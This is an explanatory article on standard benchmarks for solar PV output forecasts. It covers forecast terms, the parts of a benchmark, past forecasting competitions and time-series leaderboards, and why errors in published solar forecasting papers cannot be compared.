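# Standard benchmarks for solar output forecasts: what a shared test protocol would need to specify

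## What is a solar output forecast, and what are the parts of a benchmark?

A solar output forecast is a prediction of the electrical power that a photovoltaic (PV) plant, or a group of plants, will deliver at stated future times. PV panels turn sunlight directly into electricity, so their output varies with the sun and the clouds, not with demand. Grid operators use forecasts to decide how much reserve to hold, traders use them to sell power a day ahead, and battery operators use them to plan charging. Forecasts have become more important as more panels have been installed. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (Khan, Bakht and colleagues, 2026) reports that the world had more than 2.2 TW of PV at the end of 2024, and that PV met more than 10% of global electricity demand that year for the first time.

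A benchmark is a fixed test for forecasting models. Every model forecasts the same plants over the same period under the same rules, so that differences in error come from the models and not from the site or the weather. This section illustrates the terms with a solar farm that has a nameplate capacity (rated maximum power) of 10 MW.

### What sets the output of a plant

The largest swings in the farm's output, from sunrise to sunset and between June and December, are predictable because they follow the sun's position. Astronomers can compute that position for any place and minute years ahead, and a clear-sky model uses it to calculate the irradiance (sunlight power per square metre) that would reach the ground through a cloudless atmosphere.

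Clouds then block some of that light, and they cause nearly all the difficulty in forecasting. Under partly cloudy skies, PV output can fall to near zero within minutes (Nie, Campbell and colleagues, 2026, *SolarBench*). Weather models do best on the clouds of large systems about 1,000 km across, such as the cloud band along a warm front, according to the handbook chapter *Forecasting Solar Radiation and Photovoltaic Power* (Lorenz, Nouri and colleagues, 2024). Thunderstorm clouds are the hardest to forecast, and fog is often difficult too.

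Temperature matters less, but panels lose efficiency as they heat up, and wind cools them a little. The remaining factors are specific to the plant. Dirt, snow, shade from nearby buildings and age all lower the output. The inverter, which converts the panels' direct current into the grid's alternating current, limits output to its rating. Sometimes the grid operator orders the plant to produce less (curtailment), causing a drop that weather data can't explain. A model trained on the plant's records can learn the effects of shading and the usual dirt without anyone describing them, but it will also learn from outages and curtailed hours unless someone removes them first.

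To separate the weather from the sun's path, forecasters use the clear-sky index: the measured output divided by what a cloudless sky would give at that moment. Khan and colleagues compute the denominator as

clear-sky power = PR × C × G / 1000

where C is the plant's capacity, G is the clear-sky irradiance on a horizontal surface in watts per square metre, 1000 is the irradiance at which manufacturers rate panels, and PR is a performance ratio that lumps together losses in the panels, wiring and inverter. Say that G is 800 at noon and PR is 0.85. The 10 MW farm should then deliver 6.8 MW under a clear sky. If it delivers 3.4 MW, the index is 0.5. If the cloud stays the same until late afternoon, when G has dropped to 300, the index is still 0.5 while the power has fallen to about 1.3 MW.

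The index can rise above 1, for instance when the edges of bright clouds reflect extra light onto the panels. Nie and colleagues clip it to the range from 0.05 to 1.5 to keep out noise and outliers. The formula above ignores the tilt of the panels. A tilted array catches more of a low winter sun than a flat surface does, so its index can exceed 1 on an ordinary clear day. Other researchers simulate the clear-sky power from the plant's design or fit a curve to its output on cloudless days, so two papers may well report different indices for the same plant and hour.

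### Issue time, lead time, horizon and resolution

Suppose the farm's owner has to sell tomorrow's power this afternoon. At 13:00 a forecasting service sends 24 numbers, one for the average output in each hour of tomorrow. The issue time is 13:00, and the forecast may not use anything learned after that. The lead time is the gap between the issue time and the moment being forecast. It ranges from 11 hours for the start of tomorrow to 35 hours for the end. The horizon is the longest lead time in the forecast, so here it is 35 hours. The resolution is one hour. At a resolution of 15 minutes, the forecast would have 96 numbers. The service sends a new forecast once a day, which is the update frequency.

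Suppose the farm also has a battery, and its operator wants a new forecast every hour. At 12:00 the service predicts 8 MW for the hour starting at 13:00, at 13:00 it predicts 6 MW for the hour starting at 14:00, and at 14:00 it predicts 3 MW for the hour starting at 15:00. Together, these predictions form an hour-ahead forecast of "8, 6, 3". A single forecast issued at 12:00 for the same three hours could also read "8, 6, 3", but its last number would be much harder to get right because its lead time is three hours. Solar Forecast Arbiter's *Forecast Definitions*, the documentation of a public platform for evaluating forecasts, names this ambiguity as a common source of confusion in the industry. If the service issues a new 48-hour forecast every hour, each hour of the farm's output has 48 forecasts, and an evaluator has to state which one counts.

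A benchmark needs a rule for what its timestamps mean. In Solar Forecast Arbiter's scheme, a value labelled 17:00 may be the average from 17:00 to 18:00, the average from 16:00 to 17:00, or the output at that instant, and the forecaster must declare which.

*What Drives the Accuracy of PV Output Forecasts?* (Nguyen and Müsgens, 2021), a review of 180 papers, found no official classification for ranges of lead time. One common scheme calls everything from six hours to several days "day ahead". Another calls 6 to 24 hours "medium-term" and anything beyond that "long-term". Giving lead times in hours avoids this ambiguity.

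### Where the information comes from

Forecasters use four kinds of input, each most useful over a certain range of lead times. Only the first two in the table need equipment at or near the plant. The figures are typical values from Lorenz and colleagues.

| Input | Typical horizon | New forecast every | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent output or irradiance at the site | 15 minutes to 2 hours | 1 second to 1 hour | 1 second to 1 hour |
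| Sky cameras | 10–20 minutes | 10 seconds to 1 minute | 10 seconds to 1 minute |
| Geostationary satellites | 4–8 hours | 10–15 minutes | 10–15 minutes |
| Weather models, regional | 2–3 days | 3–6 hours | 1 hour |
| Weather models, global | 10–15 days | 6–24 hours | 1–12 hours |

Recent output is the most accurate starting point for a forecast because it shows what the plant is doing now. The simplest method that uses it is persistence, which assumes that present conditions will continue. But a meter at the plant can't detect a cloud ten kilometres away. A sky camera, a fisheye camera on the ground that photographs the whole sky, shows approaching clouds, but only those within its field of view. Satellite images cover whole continents. Software compares successive images to estimate how the clouds are drifting and extends that motion forward, which works poorly when clouds form or dissolve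 on the spot. Numerical weather prediction (NWP) starts from worldwide observations and solves the physical equations of the atmosphere, so it can simulate clouds that do not exist yet. But its grid is coarse, with cells one to several kilometres wide at best.

Lorenz and colleagues bring together several comparisons that show the lead times at which one input becomes more accurate than another. The comparisons cover forecasts of irradiance, the main ingredient of a power forecast. At eight stations in Freiburg, Germany, at one-minute resolution, sky-camera forecasts were more accurate than persistence from about 2 minutes ahead, and satellite forecasts were from about 5 minutes. In general, sky cameras are more accurate than satellites up to between 10 and 20 minutes ahead, and satellites are more accurate than weather models up to between 2 and 5 hours ahead. Beyond that, weather models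 are the main source. Blends of several inputs were more accurate than any single input at every lead time.

The lead time at which one method becomes more accurate than another depends on the time resolution and the size of the target. At a resolution of 15 minutes, satellite forecasts became more accurate than persistence about 30 minutes ahead, rather than 5. In an evaluation of 921 German PV plants, weather models beat persistence less than an hour ahead for single plants, but persistence was more accurate up to three hours ahead for the combined output of all the plants. The effects of passing clouds largely cancel out across a country, so the total changes slowly.

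The inputs deserve as much attention as the algorithm. In their own case study of a plant in Porto, Portugal, Khan and colleagues found that changing the inputs affected the error much more than swapping one good algorithm for another.

### Estimates, point forecasts and probabilistic forecasts

Many published "forecasts" are what Khan and colleagues call estimates, in which the model calculates the output at 14:00 from the weather measured at 14:00. Estimates are useful for filling gaps in a record or spotting a plant that underperforms, but not for planning, because the 14:00 measurements aren't available in the morning. They also score far better than real forecasts, because irradiance alone explains most of the variation in output.

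A true forecast comes in one of two forms. A point forecast gives one number per time step, such as 6 MW for the hour from noon. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution, usually expressed either as the chance that output stays below a chosen power, such as a 70% chance of staying below 7 MW, or as the power at chosen percentiles, such as 3 MW at the 10th and 8 MW at the 90th. Those two percentiles bound an 80% prediction interval, which should contain the actual output in eight hours out of ten.

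An 80% forecast interval should contain about 80% of the observations, and this has to be tested. In the Porto study, the 80% intervals contained only 64.5% of the observations at first, and 81.7% after a correction step. Grid operators increasingly ask for such intervals because a shortfall and a surplus of the same size have different costs, and because they use the range of plausible outcomes to decide how much reserve to hold.

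### The seven parts of a benchmark

A benchmark keeps everything fixed except the model. The list includes several choices from SolarBench, a benchmark for forecasts up to two hours ahead that Nie and colleagues published in September 2026.

1. The task: what to forecast, at which lead times and at what resolution. SolarBench asks for the five-minute average of irradiance or PV output 10, 30, 60, 90 or 120 minutes ahead. If the task stays open, readers end up comparing an error for one hour ahead with an error for the next day.

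2. The data: which plants, which period, and what to do about gaps, outages and curtailment. SolarBench uses 11 sites on five continents. If the data stay open, a model can look good because its plant stands in a desert or because its developer threw out the awkward hours.

3. The split: which days serve for training the model and which for testing it. If the split stays open, researchers can pick the test days on which their model does best, and Nguyen and Müsgens did find some evidence of such cherry-picking.

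4. The permitted information: what a model may use at the issue time. If this stays open, one team feeds its model the weather as it turned out and another feeds it the weather as predicted, and the gap is not trivial. Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting*, swapped after-the-fact weather for values predicted 24 hours earlier, and their error rose by 13.1% under one test design and by 4.2% under another.

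5. The reference forecast: a simple method that every model has to beat, such as persistence or climatology (the historical average for that time of day and year). If there is no reference, nobody can tell a good model from an easy site. On SolarBench's measure of relative error, persistence at 60 minutes scored 0.19 in Nottingham and 0.38 in Akwatia, so a forecaster in Akwatia starts with twice the difficulty.

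6. The error measure: how to turn thousands of misses into one figure, and what to divide it by. Nguyen and Müsgens counted at least 18 measures in use. If the measure stays open, the same forecast can look excellent or dreadful: a typical miss of 0.9 MW at the 10 MW farm is 9% of capacity, but 60% of average output if the farm averages 1.5 MW.

7. The reporting rules: which results each participant must publish, for which sites and lead times, and how the organiser treats missing forecasts. If these stay open, participants can leave out the hard cases. This happens in practice, according to Möhrlen, Zack and Lerner (2019), in *Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions*. Their remedy is to delete any period that one participant missed for all the participants.

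The parts also have to fit together. Möhrlen and colleagues give an example of bad design in which the organiser asks for hour-ahead forecasts but sends participants new measurements only once a day. Participants may then have to forecast the next hour when their newest measurements are most of a day old.

### Trial, benchmark and competition

Möhrlen and colleagues wrote their guide for Task 36 of IEA Wind, the International Energy Agency's wind research programme, but it also covers solar power. They define a trial as an exercise to test the features and quality of a renewable energy forecast. A private company normally runs it for commercial purposes, with one or more participants. A benchmark has the same aim, but an institution or its agent normally runs it, with several participants, who may be commercial providers or academics. They treat a trial as a subset of a benchmark, and the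 same seven parts must be specified for both.

The owner of the 10 MW farm is running a trial if they ask four companies to forecast its output for three months and then sign a contract with one of them. *The weather intelligence for renewable energies benchmarking exercise* describes a benchmark in the Task 36 sense, in which a European research network had participants forecast the output of two wind farms and two PV plants to compare modelling approaches and input data.

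The guide does not define a competition. The term usually means a contest that anyone may enter, with a published scoring rule, a closing date, a ranking and often prize money. In a trial, by contrast, the buyer invites the suppliers. A competition is meant to produce a winner, while a benchmark is meant to measure how well different methods work and may not have a single winner. A competition can become a benchmark if the organisers keep the data and scoring code public afterwards.

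Machine-learning researchers use "benchmark" in another, slightly different sense. SolarBench is a package of data, rules and code that anyone can download, with no entry list or closing date. Researchers could run the same test on a model built in 2028 as on one built in 2026. This kind of benchmark is more useful for comparing the results of published papers, because their authors never enter the same event.

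## Why do forecasting fields test their models on common data?

A model's measured error depends on both its quality and the difficulty of the test, as the SolarBench scores for Nottingham and Akwatia showed. When two papers use different plants, readers therefore cannot tell how much of the difference in error comes from the models and how much from sky conditions.

When two models forecast the same plant over the same hours, most of the difficulty cancels out of the comparison. Suppose model A's error in hour i is dᵢ + aᵢ and model B's is dᵢ + bᵢ, where dᵢ is the part that any model would get wrong in that hour's weather. The difference between the errors is then aᵢ − bᵢ. A morning of broken cloud, for example, raises both errors but leaves the difference roughly unchanged. The cancellation is never perfect, since an hour that is hard for one model may be easy for another, but with a few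 months of shared data we can detect a gap that noise would hide if the models were tested on different data.

A common test also stops authors from cherry-picking favourable conditions, which they can do without dishonesty if they stop testing other conditions once the results look good.

The third benefit, which takes years to appear, is that results accumulate. In *Probabilistic solar forecasting*, Gneiting, Lerch and Schulz (2023) reused the data, code and test rules of an earlier study of day-ahead irradiance forecasts at seven US stations, with 2017–2019 for training and 2020 for testing. This let them compare three other methods with the earlier study's method on equal terms. They also repeat an older complaint that many papers avoid comparison with established models, and that some skip even the naive ones.

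### The M competitions

The researcher Spyros Makridakis did much to establish open contests among forecasters. In 1979 he and Michèle Hibon published a comparison of forecasting methods on real time series. The statistician Rob Hyndman, in *M4 Forecasting Competition*, calls it the first serious attempt at a large empirical evaluation and says it created heated discussion. The discussion was heated partly because simple models had beaten ARIMA, the sophisticated statistical method of the day, which predicts a series from its own past values and past errors.

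Makridakis then turned the exercise into a contest, the first M competition, in 1982. The design has changed little since. The organisers release the history of many series, withhold the last part of each, and score every entry on that part in the same way. Simple models beat ARIMA again in the first two rounds, according to Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020). A summary in *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022) extends the pattern to the third round, reporting that sophisticated methods generally failed to beat simple ones and did worse on noisy series, and that averages of several methods did well in the first and third rounds.

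The fourth round, M4, had 100,000 series, and 49 of its 248 contestants submitted valid forecasts. Combinations did well again, but the top two entries relied on complex machine-learning methods, as *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) points out. One of them weighted nine simpler methods according to the statistical features of each series, such as its trend and seasonality. Machine-learning methods also did well in M5, which used daily sales at Walmart stores. *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021) considers the old finding about simple methods reversed and credits newer ideas such as cross-learning, in which one model trains on many series at once.

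The same kind of test that had produced this result overturned it decades later. If each side had used its own data, the defenders of simple methods could have attributed the new results to series that were easy to forecast. According to Hyndman, the contests also shifted the field's attention from the mathematical properties of models to which models forecast well.

The M4 organisers wrote down their predictions before the contest and reproduced the vast majority of the entries afterwards. In M5, they reproduced only the winning entries and a few others from the top 50.

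### The solar track of GEFCom2014

The best-known common test in energy forecasting is the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 (GEFCom2014). According to *Global energy forecasting competitions*, a blog post from the time, the contest was held because researchers had suggested many approaches, and without head-to-head comparisons it was not always clear which to keep and which to discard. It had four tracks, on electricity demand, prices, wind power and solar power, and attracted 581 participants from 61 countries (Hong, Pinson and colleagues, 2016, *Probabilistic energy forecasting*).

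The solar track covered three neighbouring zones in Australia, whose exact locations the organisers did not disclose. Entrants received hourly output as a share of capacity and 12 weather variables from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), such as cloud cover and solar radiation at the surface. *Generation and Evaluation of Space-Time Trajectories of Photovoltaic Power* (2016) gives the data's span as April 2012 to the end of June 2014, about 800 days per zone. The weather inputs were real forecasts, issued each day at midnight, so the test included their errors.

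The contest ran for 15 weeks. Each week the organisers released more data and set a new task, so the answers to one task became training data for the next, and models had to keep working as the seasons changed. Only the last 12 of the 15 tasks counted. Entrants submitted quantiles rather than single numbers, and the organisers scored them with the pinball loss, a penalty that depends on which side of the quantile the outcome falls. *Winners Announced for Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014* (2015) lists Huang and Perry of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, first in the solar track, with an average loss of 1.21%.

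Later researchers could compare their own results with that number. González Ordiano, Gröll and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Energy Forecasting using Quantile Regressions*, ran a new method on the same tasks and came close to the winner's accuracy in a similar time on a much less powerful computer. Without the contest, they would have had to rebuild the winner's method to make the comparison, and readers would have had to trust their version of it.

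### WeatherBench

Weather forecasters had routinely scored their forecasts for decades, but the machine-learning researchers who entered the field each tested on their own variables, regions and years. To give them a common test, Stephan Rasp and colleagues released WeatherBench in 2020. It put ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, on coarse global grids that a university group could handle. The main task was to predict the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface (roughly 5.5 km up) and the temperature at 850 hPa (roughly 1.5 km up), three and five days ahead, for 2017 and 2018. Forecasts were scored by RMSE, weighted by the area of each grid cell. Rasp and colleagues also published scores for persistence, climatology and ECMWF's own physical model, which was far more accurate than the first neural networks.

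Within about three years, machine-learning models had improved enough to need a harder test. WeatherBench 2, from 2023, uses finer data and more variables, takes 2020 as its main test year, and includes scores for probabilistic forecasts. On many of its headline scores, the best learned models matched or beat ECMWF's leading physical forecast. Weather services could not easily dismiss this result, because the same table listed scores for both the learned models and the physical model.

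The headline scores of both versions of WeatherBench leave out clouds and sunlight at the ground, so a weather model can rank high on them and still be a poor source of solar forecasts.

### General time-series benchmarks in 2026

The newest common tests are largely independent of subject. They exist because of foundation models for time series, which train once on a huge mixed collection of data and then forecast series they have never seen (zero-shot forecasting).

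GIFT-Eval has the most entries. *TW3Cast* (2026), a report on one of the submissions, counted 129 with complete results on 14 September 2026. The benchmark holds 144,000 series from seven domains, including energy, and keeps the final 10% of each dataset for testing (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024, *GIFT-Eval*). It has 97 configurations, each made up of one dataset at one time resolution and one forecast horizon.

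*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) has 100 tasks from 96 datasets, 26 of them on energy. Its main addition is covariates, extra inputs such as prices, holidays or weather, which 46 of the tasks include. It measures skill against seasonal naive, a baseline that repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle, such as the same hour yesterday. On the 42 tasks whose covariates change over time, the model Chronos-2 had a skill score of 47.0% with them and 40.9% without. Most foundation models did not use the covariates.

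By this measure, fev-bench is much closer to PV forecasting than GIFT-Eval, which has no tasks with covariates. Beyond about six hours ahead, a PV forecast depends mainly on a weather forecast, so a benchmark that leaves out weather forecasts doesn't test PV forecasting at those horizons.

The top models on fev-bench change within months. Chronos-2 led when Shchur and colleagues published their results. In September 2026, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the leaderboard had grown to 29 methods, with TimesFM-3, two variants of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 in the first five places. By 11 November it had 40 entries.

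### How a common test goes wrong

Researchers learn a little about a fixed test set from every published score, and after hundreds of attempts the best result is partly due to luck. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that repeated reuse encourages tuning to the benchmark, so that a good score reflects adaptation to one set of data more than general ability. The same feedback can also help researchers make better forecasts. For *The value of feedback in forecasting competitions*, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2011) ran an online contest with a public leaderboard and let competitors revise their forecasts, and accuracy improved significantly.

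The test answers for the GIFT-Eval benchmark are public, so only self-restraint keeps entrants from tuning on them. The TW3Cast team, whose system sends each series to one of several lightly adapted foundation models, deliberately made every choice using the training data. Nobody can check that every competitor does the same. Pretrained models may also have seen the test series during training.

The choice of metric also affects which models score best. On WeatherBench, RMSE favours smooth fields. When a storm's position is uncertain, a model scores better by blurring the storm over a wide area than by predicting a sharp one in slightly the wrong place. Similarly, a solar model trained on RMSE blurs passing clouds into a steady, middling output, which is of little use to a battery operator who needs to know about ramps.

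One dataset can come to represent a whole field. *Ensemble Complexity in Photovoltaic Forecasting* (September 2026) still uses the GEFCom2014 solar data, which cover three neighbouring zones in one country and end more than 12 years ago. Papers no longer run the same test on these data, so the errors in the following three can't be compared. The 2016 study of space-time trajectories trained on half of the record and tested on the other half. *Efficient Deterministic Renewable Energy Forecasting Guided by Multiple-Location Weather Data* (2024) uses its own split, with December 2012 for validation, and produces single-valued forecasts, although the data were made for a probabilistic contest. *Ensemble Complexity in Photovoltaic Forecasting* uses a reprocessed copy in which each site's series is shifted by ten rows, or ten hours.

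Researchers can also choose favorable datasets from a shared collection. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) illustrates this with a deliberately silly method for time-series classification, which discards the first quarter of every series and then applies the standard baseline. The method beats the baseline on all 20 datasets hand-picked from the archive, but its advantage disappears on the full archive.

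### How far do rankings move?

Several teams have measured this by holding the models fixed and changing the test. The changes in the table run from large to negligible.

| What changed in the test | What happened to the ranking | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Four datasets, chosen to suit one method | 46% of 13 methods could come first, 77% in the top three | Roque and colleagues |
| Individual customers instead of the market total | A simple baseline fell from 2nd to 17th of 19 | Islam and Mohammed |
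| Prediction intervals instead of point forecasts | The best point method came 11th of 25 | Islam and Mohammed |
| A 12-month horizon instead of six months | No method moved more than three places | Islam and Mohammed |
| Equal weight for each domain | Nearly identical order | Shchur and colleagues |

The first row comes from *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024), which ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 well-known datasets and then searched for the subset that made each method look best. Choosing three datasets, a common number in published papers, could make more than 54% of the methods rank first. These figures show how much authors can influence a ranking through their choice of datasets, but they don't measure how many authors do so. The neural networks TCN and Informer ranked anywhere from 1st to 13th depending on the dataset, while the ranking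 of ETS, a classical smoothing method, varied much less.

*Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) used monthly sales from a marketplace for technical field work. Its baseline was last year's value for the same month, adjusted for recent momentum. In a typical month, the market total moves by 7% of its average level and the median customer by 32%, because the swings of thousands of customers cancel in the total. Almost any method can fit a smooth total, so better methods have no advantage on it. The M5 sales data showed the same pattern, with a baseline of this kind ranking first of seven on the total and last on single products in single stores. The effect was weaker on Australian tourism data, as expected under this explanation, because the individual series are already smooth.

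PV forecasting is similar. In the German evaluation that Lorenz and colleagues describe, persistence was better than a weather model at predicting combined output two hours ahead, but the weather model was better for single plants. A benchmark of national totals and one of individual plants could therefore each correctly rank a different method first.

*What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (Sikder and Pillutla, November 2026), the most detailed check of the current leaderboards, examines their resolution, defined as the smallest true gap between two models that a standard significance test would find four times out of five. GIFT-Eval orders its entries by average rank over 97 configurations, but by the paper's count these come from only 28 datasets, and results on configurations of the same dataset are correlated. Its resolution is 6.8 rank places, while the median gap between neighbours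 in the top ten is 0.91. Detecting a gap that small would take about 48 times as many datasets, because uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of their number.

Gaps this small can reverse without anyone rerunning a model. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three datasets, so A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Two new models are then added, and they rank last on the first two datasets and between B and A on the third. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, so B leads with its unchanged average of 1.67. Sikder and Pillutla replayed the history of four leaderboards and found 43 such reversals within the top tens, across 31 of 226 updates.

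Settings that leaderboards don't record can affect errors more than the choice among top-ranked models. Cutting the history that each model receives to 512 time steps raised the errors of TimesFM-2.5 and Toto, two open foundation models, by 15.3% each, which is more than the 11.8% gap across the top ten of the GIFT-Eval leaderboard.

Rankings can still separate broad groups of models. On fev-bench, foundation models as a group stayed well ahead of classical methods however Shchur and colleagues weighted the tasks. The evidence undermines the finer order that researchers often quote, such as which model is third and which is fifth.

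### What organisers can do about it

More test data helps only if the data are independent. Roque and colleagues estimate that going from three datasets to six cuts the risk of picking the wrong model as best by about 40%. Of the six leaderboards Sikder and Pillutla studied, only BOOM, a benchmark with 2,554 series from computer monitoring, could distinguish every model in its top ten from the next one in the ranking. When they treated series from the same domain as one source, leaving 23 groups, BOOM could distinguish only five of the nine neighbouring pairs. The problem is severe for PV plants, because a hundred plants under the same cloud bank amount to far fewer than a hundred independent tests. The three adjoining zones of GEFCom2014 are probably closer to one test than to three.

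Organisers can also hide the test data or run live tests, which collect forecasts before the outcomes happen. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a live platform that has run for a year on energy series. Shchur and colleagues argue that neither method suits day-to-day development. With hidden data, the organiser has to limit the number of submissions, and researchers cannot see on which series their model fails. With live tests, researchers wait months for results. Shchur and colleagues want both kinds of test used alongside public benchmarks, which seems right for PV as well. The outcome of a day-ahead PV forecast is known within a day or two, but a live test still needs a full year to include every season.

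A live test also needs its own data rules. *A Hybrid Strategy for Probabilistic Forecasting and Trading of Aggregated Wind-Solar Power* (2025) describes HEFTCom2024, a later contest on an offshore wind farm and the solar plants of eastern England. During its online phase, entrants received solar measurements about a day late and wind measurements about a week late, so even a persistence forecast had to start from old data.

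HEFTCom2024 had a second ranking, based on trading in the British wholesale electricity market. This addresses the complaint about metrics most directly because it scores forecasts by what someone can do with them, but the results also depend on prices and trading strategy. Most benchmarks instead use several accuracy measures. fev-bench, for example, scores point forecasts and quantiles separately. Zhang and colleagues also report how well each model handles particular features of a series, such as trend or changing seasonality, on test cases they can regenerate. On real data with a given feature, the models this method picked did better than the overall leader.

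Sikder and Pillutla propose that leaderboards put models in the same tier when the data cannot separate them, and use a score that does not depend on which other models are entered. The tiers also depend on the scoring rule, since GIFT-Eval's top tier has three entries under its current rule and 17 under the proposed one. TimesFM-3, whose weights anyone can download, is in the top tier under both rules, whereas nine of the top ten entries in the official table declare no code for reproducing their results.

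## Why can published solar forecast errors not be compared?

Most solar forecasting papers have no common test, not even an imperfect one like the leaderboards. Anyone who wants to know which kind of model forecasts PV output best has to compare errors that different teams measured on different plants with different formulas. For their 2021 preprint *What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?*, Thi Ngoc Nguyen and Felix Müsgens collected every paper on the subject they could find from 2007 to 2020 and used regression to try to separate the effect of the model on the reported errors from the effect of the test.

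### From 180 papers to 66

Of the 180 papers, 66 (37%) qualified for the database. Each paper had to state its horizon, resolution and test set, and explain how it calculated and normalised its errors, but many did not. Some papers never mentioned whether their forecasts were hourly or daily, and others reported a normalised error without giving the divisor. Poor reporting does not explain every exclusion, because the database also left out forecasts more than two days ahead, forecasts of daily averages, and papers that used only less common error measures.

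The papers reported 1,136 error values from 74 regions in 17 countries, each the average error for one model. The mean is 9.2%, and the values range from almost zero to just over 100%.

Of the 18 or more error measures in use, nine remained in the database: RMSE, MAE and MAPE (mean absolute percentage error), each normalised in three ways. The choice of divisor alone can change an error several-fold, as the 10 MW farm example showed. Going by the preprint's formulas, MAPE normalised by capacity and MAE normalised by capacity are the same measure under two names, and both are among the five most common in the database.

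The tests also ranged in length from one day to two years. The median was 90 days, about one season, and only 389 of the values (34%) came from tests of at least a year.

### What the regressions found

The main regression treats each reported error as a sum:

error = constant + a × test days + b × publication year + c × number of data-processing techniques + a term for the horizon class + a term for the model type

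Data-processing techniques are steps such as rescaling the inputs or adding numerical weather prediction (NWP) variables. The regression coefficients are the ones that minimize the sum of squared differences between the formula's results and the reported errors. Each coefficient estimates how many percentage points the error changes when one item changes and the others stay the same. One regression uses all the values, and a second uses only those from tests of a year or more.

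| Change | All 1,136 values | 389 values from tests of a year or more |
|---|---|---|
| One more day in the test | +0.009 | +0.010 |
| Day-ahead forecast instead of less than an hour ahead | +0.4 (could be chance) | +6.1 |
| Hybrid model instead of a classical one | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Machine-learning model instead of a classical one | +0.4 (could be chance) | +2.0 (could be chance) |
| Physical model instead of a classical one | +7.7 | −1.7 (could be chance) |
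| Paper published one year later | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Share of the variance explained | 16% | 37% |

The coefficient for test length is 0.010 points a day, or 3.65 points over a year. If a paper with a one-year test reports an error of 9%, the regression predicts about 12.7% for an otherwise identical paper with a two-year test. That gap is slightly larger than the advantage of hybrid models, which feed the output of one kind of model, often a physical one, into another. A reader who ignores test length can therefore mistake a short test for a better model.

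The second row gives the strongest reason to use long tests. In the full database, day-ahead forecasts look hardly worse than forecasts for the next hour, which is implausible. The long tests show the expected gap, 6.1 points. Short tests seem to hide how much harder it is to forecast a day ahead, so *What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?* recommends at least a year of test data.

Machine-learning models did no better than classical ones, although machine-learning and hybrid models made up 81% of the database. The August 2021 conference version of *What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?* removed the main sources of bias from the comparison, and the day-ahead error of machine-learning models rose from 17.5% of average output to 35%. It concluded that differences between tests can make the newest methods look better than they are.

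### How far to trust the regressions

The regression pools all nine measures into one column called "error" and has no terms for the measure a paper used, the site or the climate. If papers on hybrid models divided their errors by capacity more often than papers on classical models, the difference would appear in the regression as an advantage of hybrid models. The coefficients alone don't show how much of the 2.5 to 3.5 points comes from this, and finding out would require going back to the database.

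The regression also fits the full database loosely, explaining 16% of the variance. Its predictions are typically off by 9.0 points, when the average forecast error is only 9.2. The 1,136 values are also not all independent. They come from 66 papers, about 17 from each, and values from the same paper usually share a plant and a test period. Ordinary least squares assumes independence, so the published standard errors understate the uncertainty.

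The increase of 3.65 points a year is also hard to attribute to test length. Extending a test from three months to twelve adds new seasons and should make it harder, but a second year mostly repeats the first. Papers with two-year tests probably differ in some other way, such as having cloudier sites or dividing the error by a smaller number.

The trend over time has a similar weakness. The average error fell from 35% in 2007 to under 8% in 2020, but the list of sources contains only one paper from 2007.

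A small change in the sample can reverse a finding. In the preprint, models that used the clear-sky index had errors 3.2 points higher than models that did not, and the wavelet transform, which splits a series into fast and slow components, had no clear effect. The version published in 2022 drew on 69 papers, and its abstract lists the clear-sky index and the wavelet transform among the most effective techniques.

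### A second attempt, with skill scores

A skill score should remove much of this problem because it divides a model's error by the error of a simple reference forecast on the same data. This cancels the divisor used to normalise the errors and some of the effect of the site's difficulty. Nguyen and Müsgens (2022) therefore repeated the exercise with skill scores in *A Meta-Analysis of Solar Forecasting Based on Skill Score*, this time including forecasts of irradiance. They read 320 papers in full and could use 188, which supplied 4,687 values. They excluded 22 papers for missing or unclear information and another 96, almost a third of those read, because those papers computed the score from a different error measure or against an unusual reference.

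Among the papers that remained, skill scores still depended heavily on the reference. Suppose a model at the 10 MW farm has an RMSE of 1.0 MW. Its skill is 37.5% against persistence with an RMSE of 1.6 MW, but 20% against smart persistence with an RMSE of 1.25 MW. The hardest of the three references in the database to beat is a weighted mix of smart persistence and climatology. Scores against plain persistence were 11 to 52 points higher than scores against that mix, depending on the horizon, and scores against smart persistence were 9 to 27 points higher.

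Measuring skill against a reference forecast did not remove the effect of climate either. For forecasts up to an hour ahead, skill was about 8 points higher in snowy climates than in warm temperate ones, and about 20 points lower in polar ones. Sites that are hard to forecast raise the errors of both the model and the reference, but not necessarily in proportion.

The second study also contradicted the first study's main result, that hybrid models do best. Hybrids beat simple time-series methods by 8.6 points of skill up to an hour ahead, but trailed them by 19 points at one to six hours and by 11 points beyond that. Only ensemble–hybrids, which average several models as well as chaining them, were ahead at all three ranges. Some of the reversal may come from the studies sorting models into types differently. Still, it would have been a mistake to apply the first study's result to day-ahead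 forecasts a year later.

Nguyen and Müsgens also report fast progress, but it was uneven. Skill rose by 3 points in the thirteen years to 2019 and then by 10 points between 2021 and 2022. Either forecasting improved abruptly or the newest papers used easier tests, and a database of published scores isn't enough to tell which.

### Is there cherry-picking?

*What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?* reports that errors averaged 2.7% in tests that lasted a single day, against about 10% in all other tests, and treats this gap as evidence of cherry-picking. In one subset, the one-day tests had an average nRMSE of 0.03% of mean output. For a farm that averages 1.5 MW, that is a typical miss of 450 watts, roughly the rating of one panel.

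Test length alone doesn't explain the gap. The regression would put a one-day test about 2 points below a test of average length, but the actual difference is more than 7 points.

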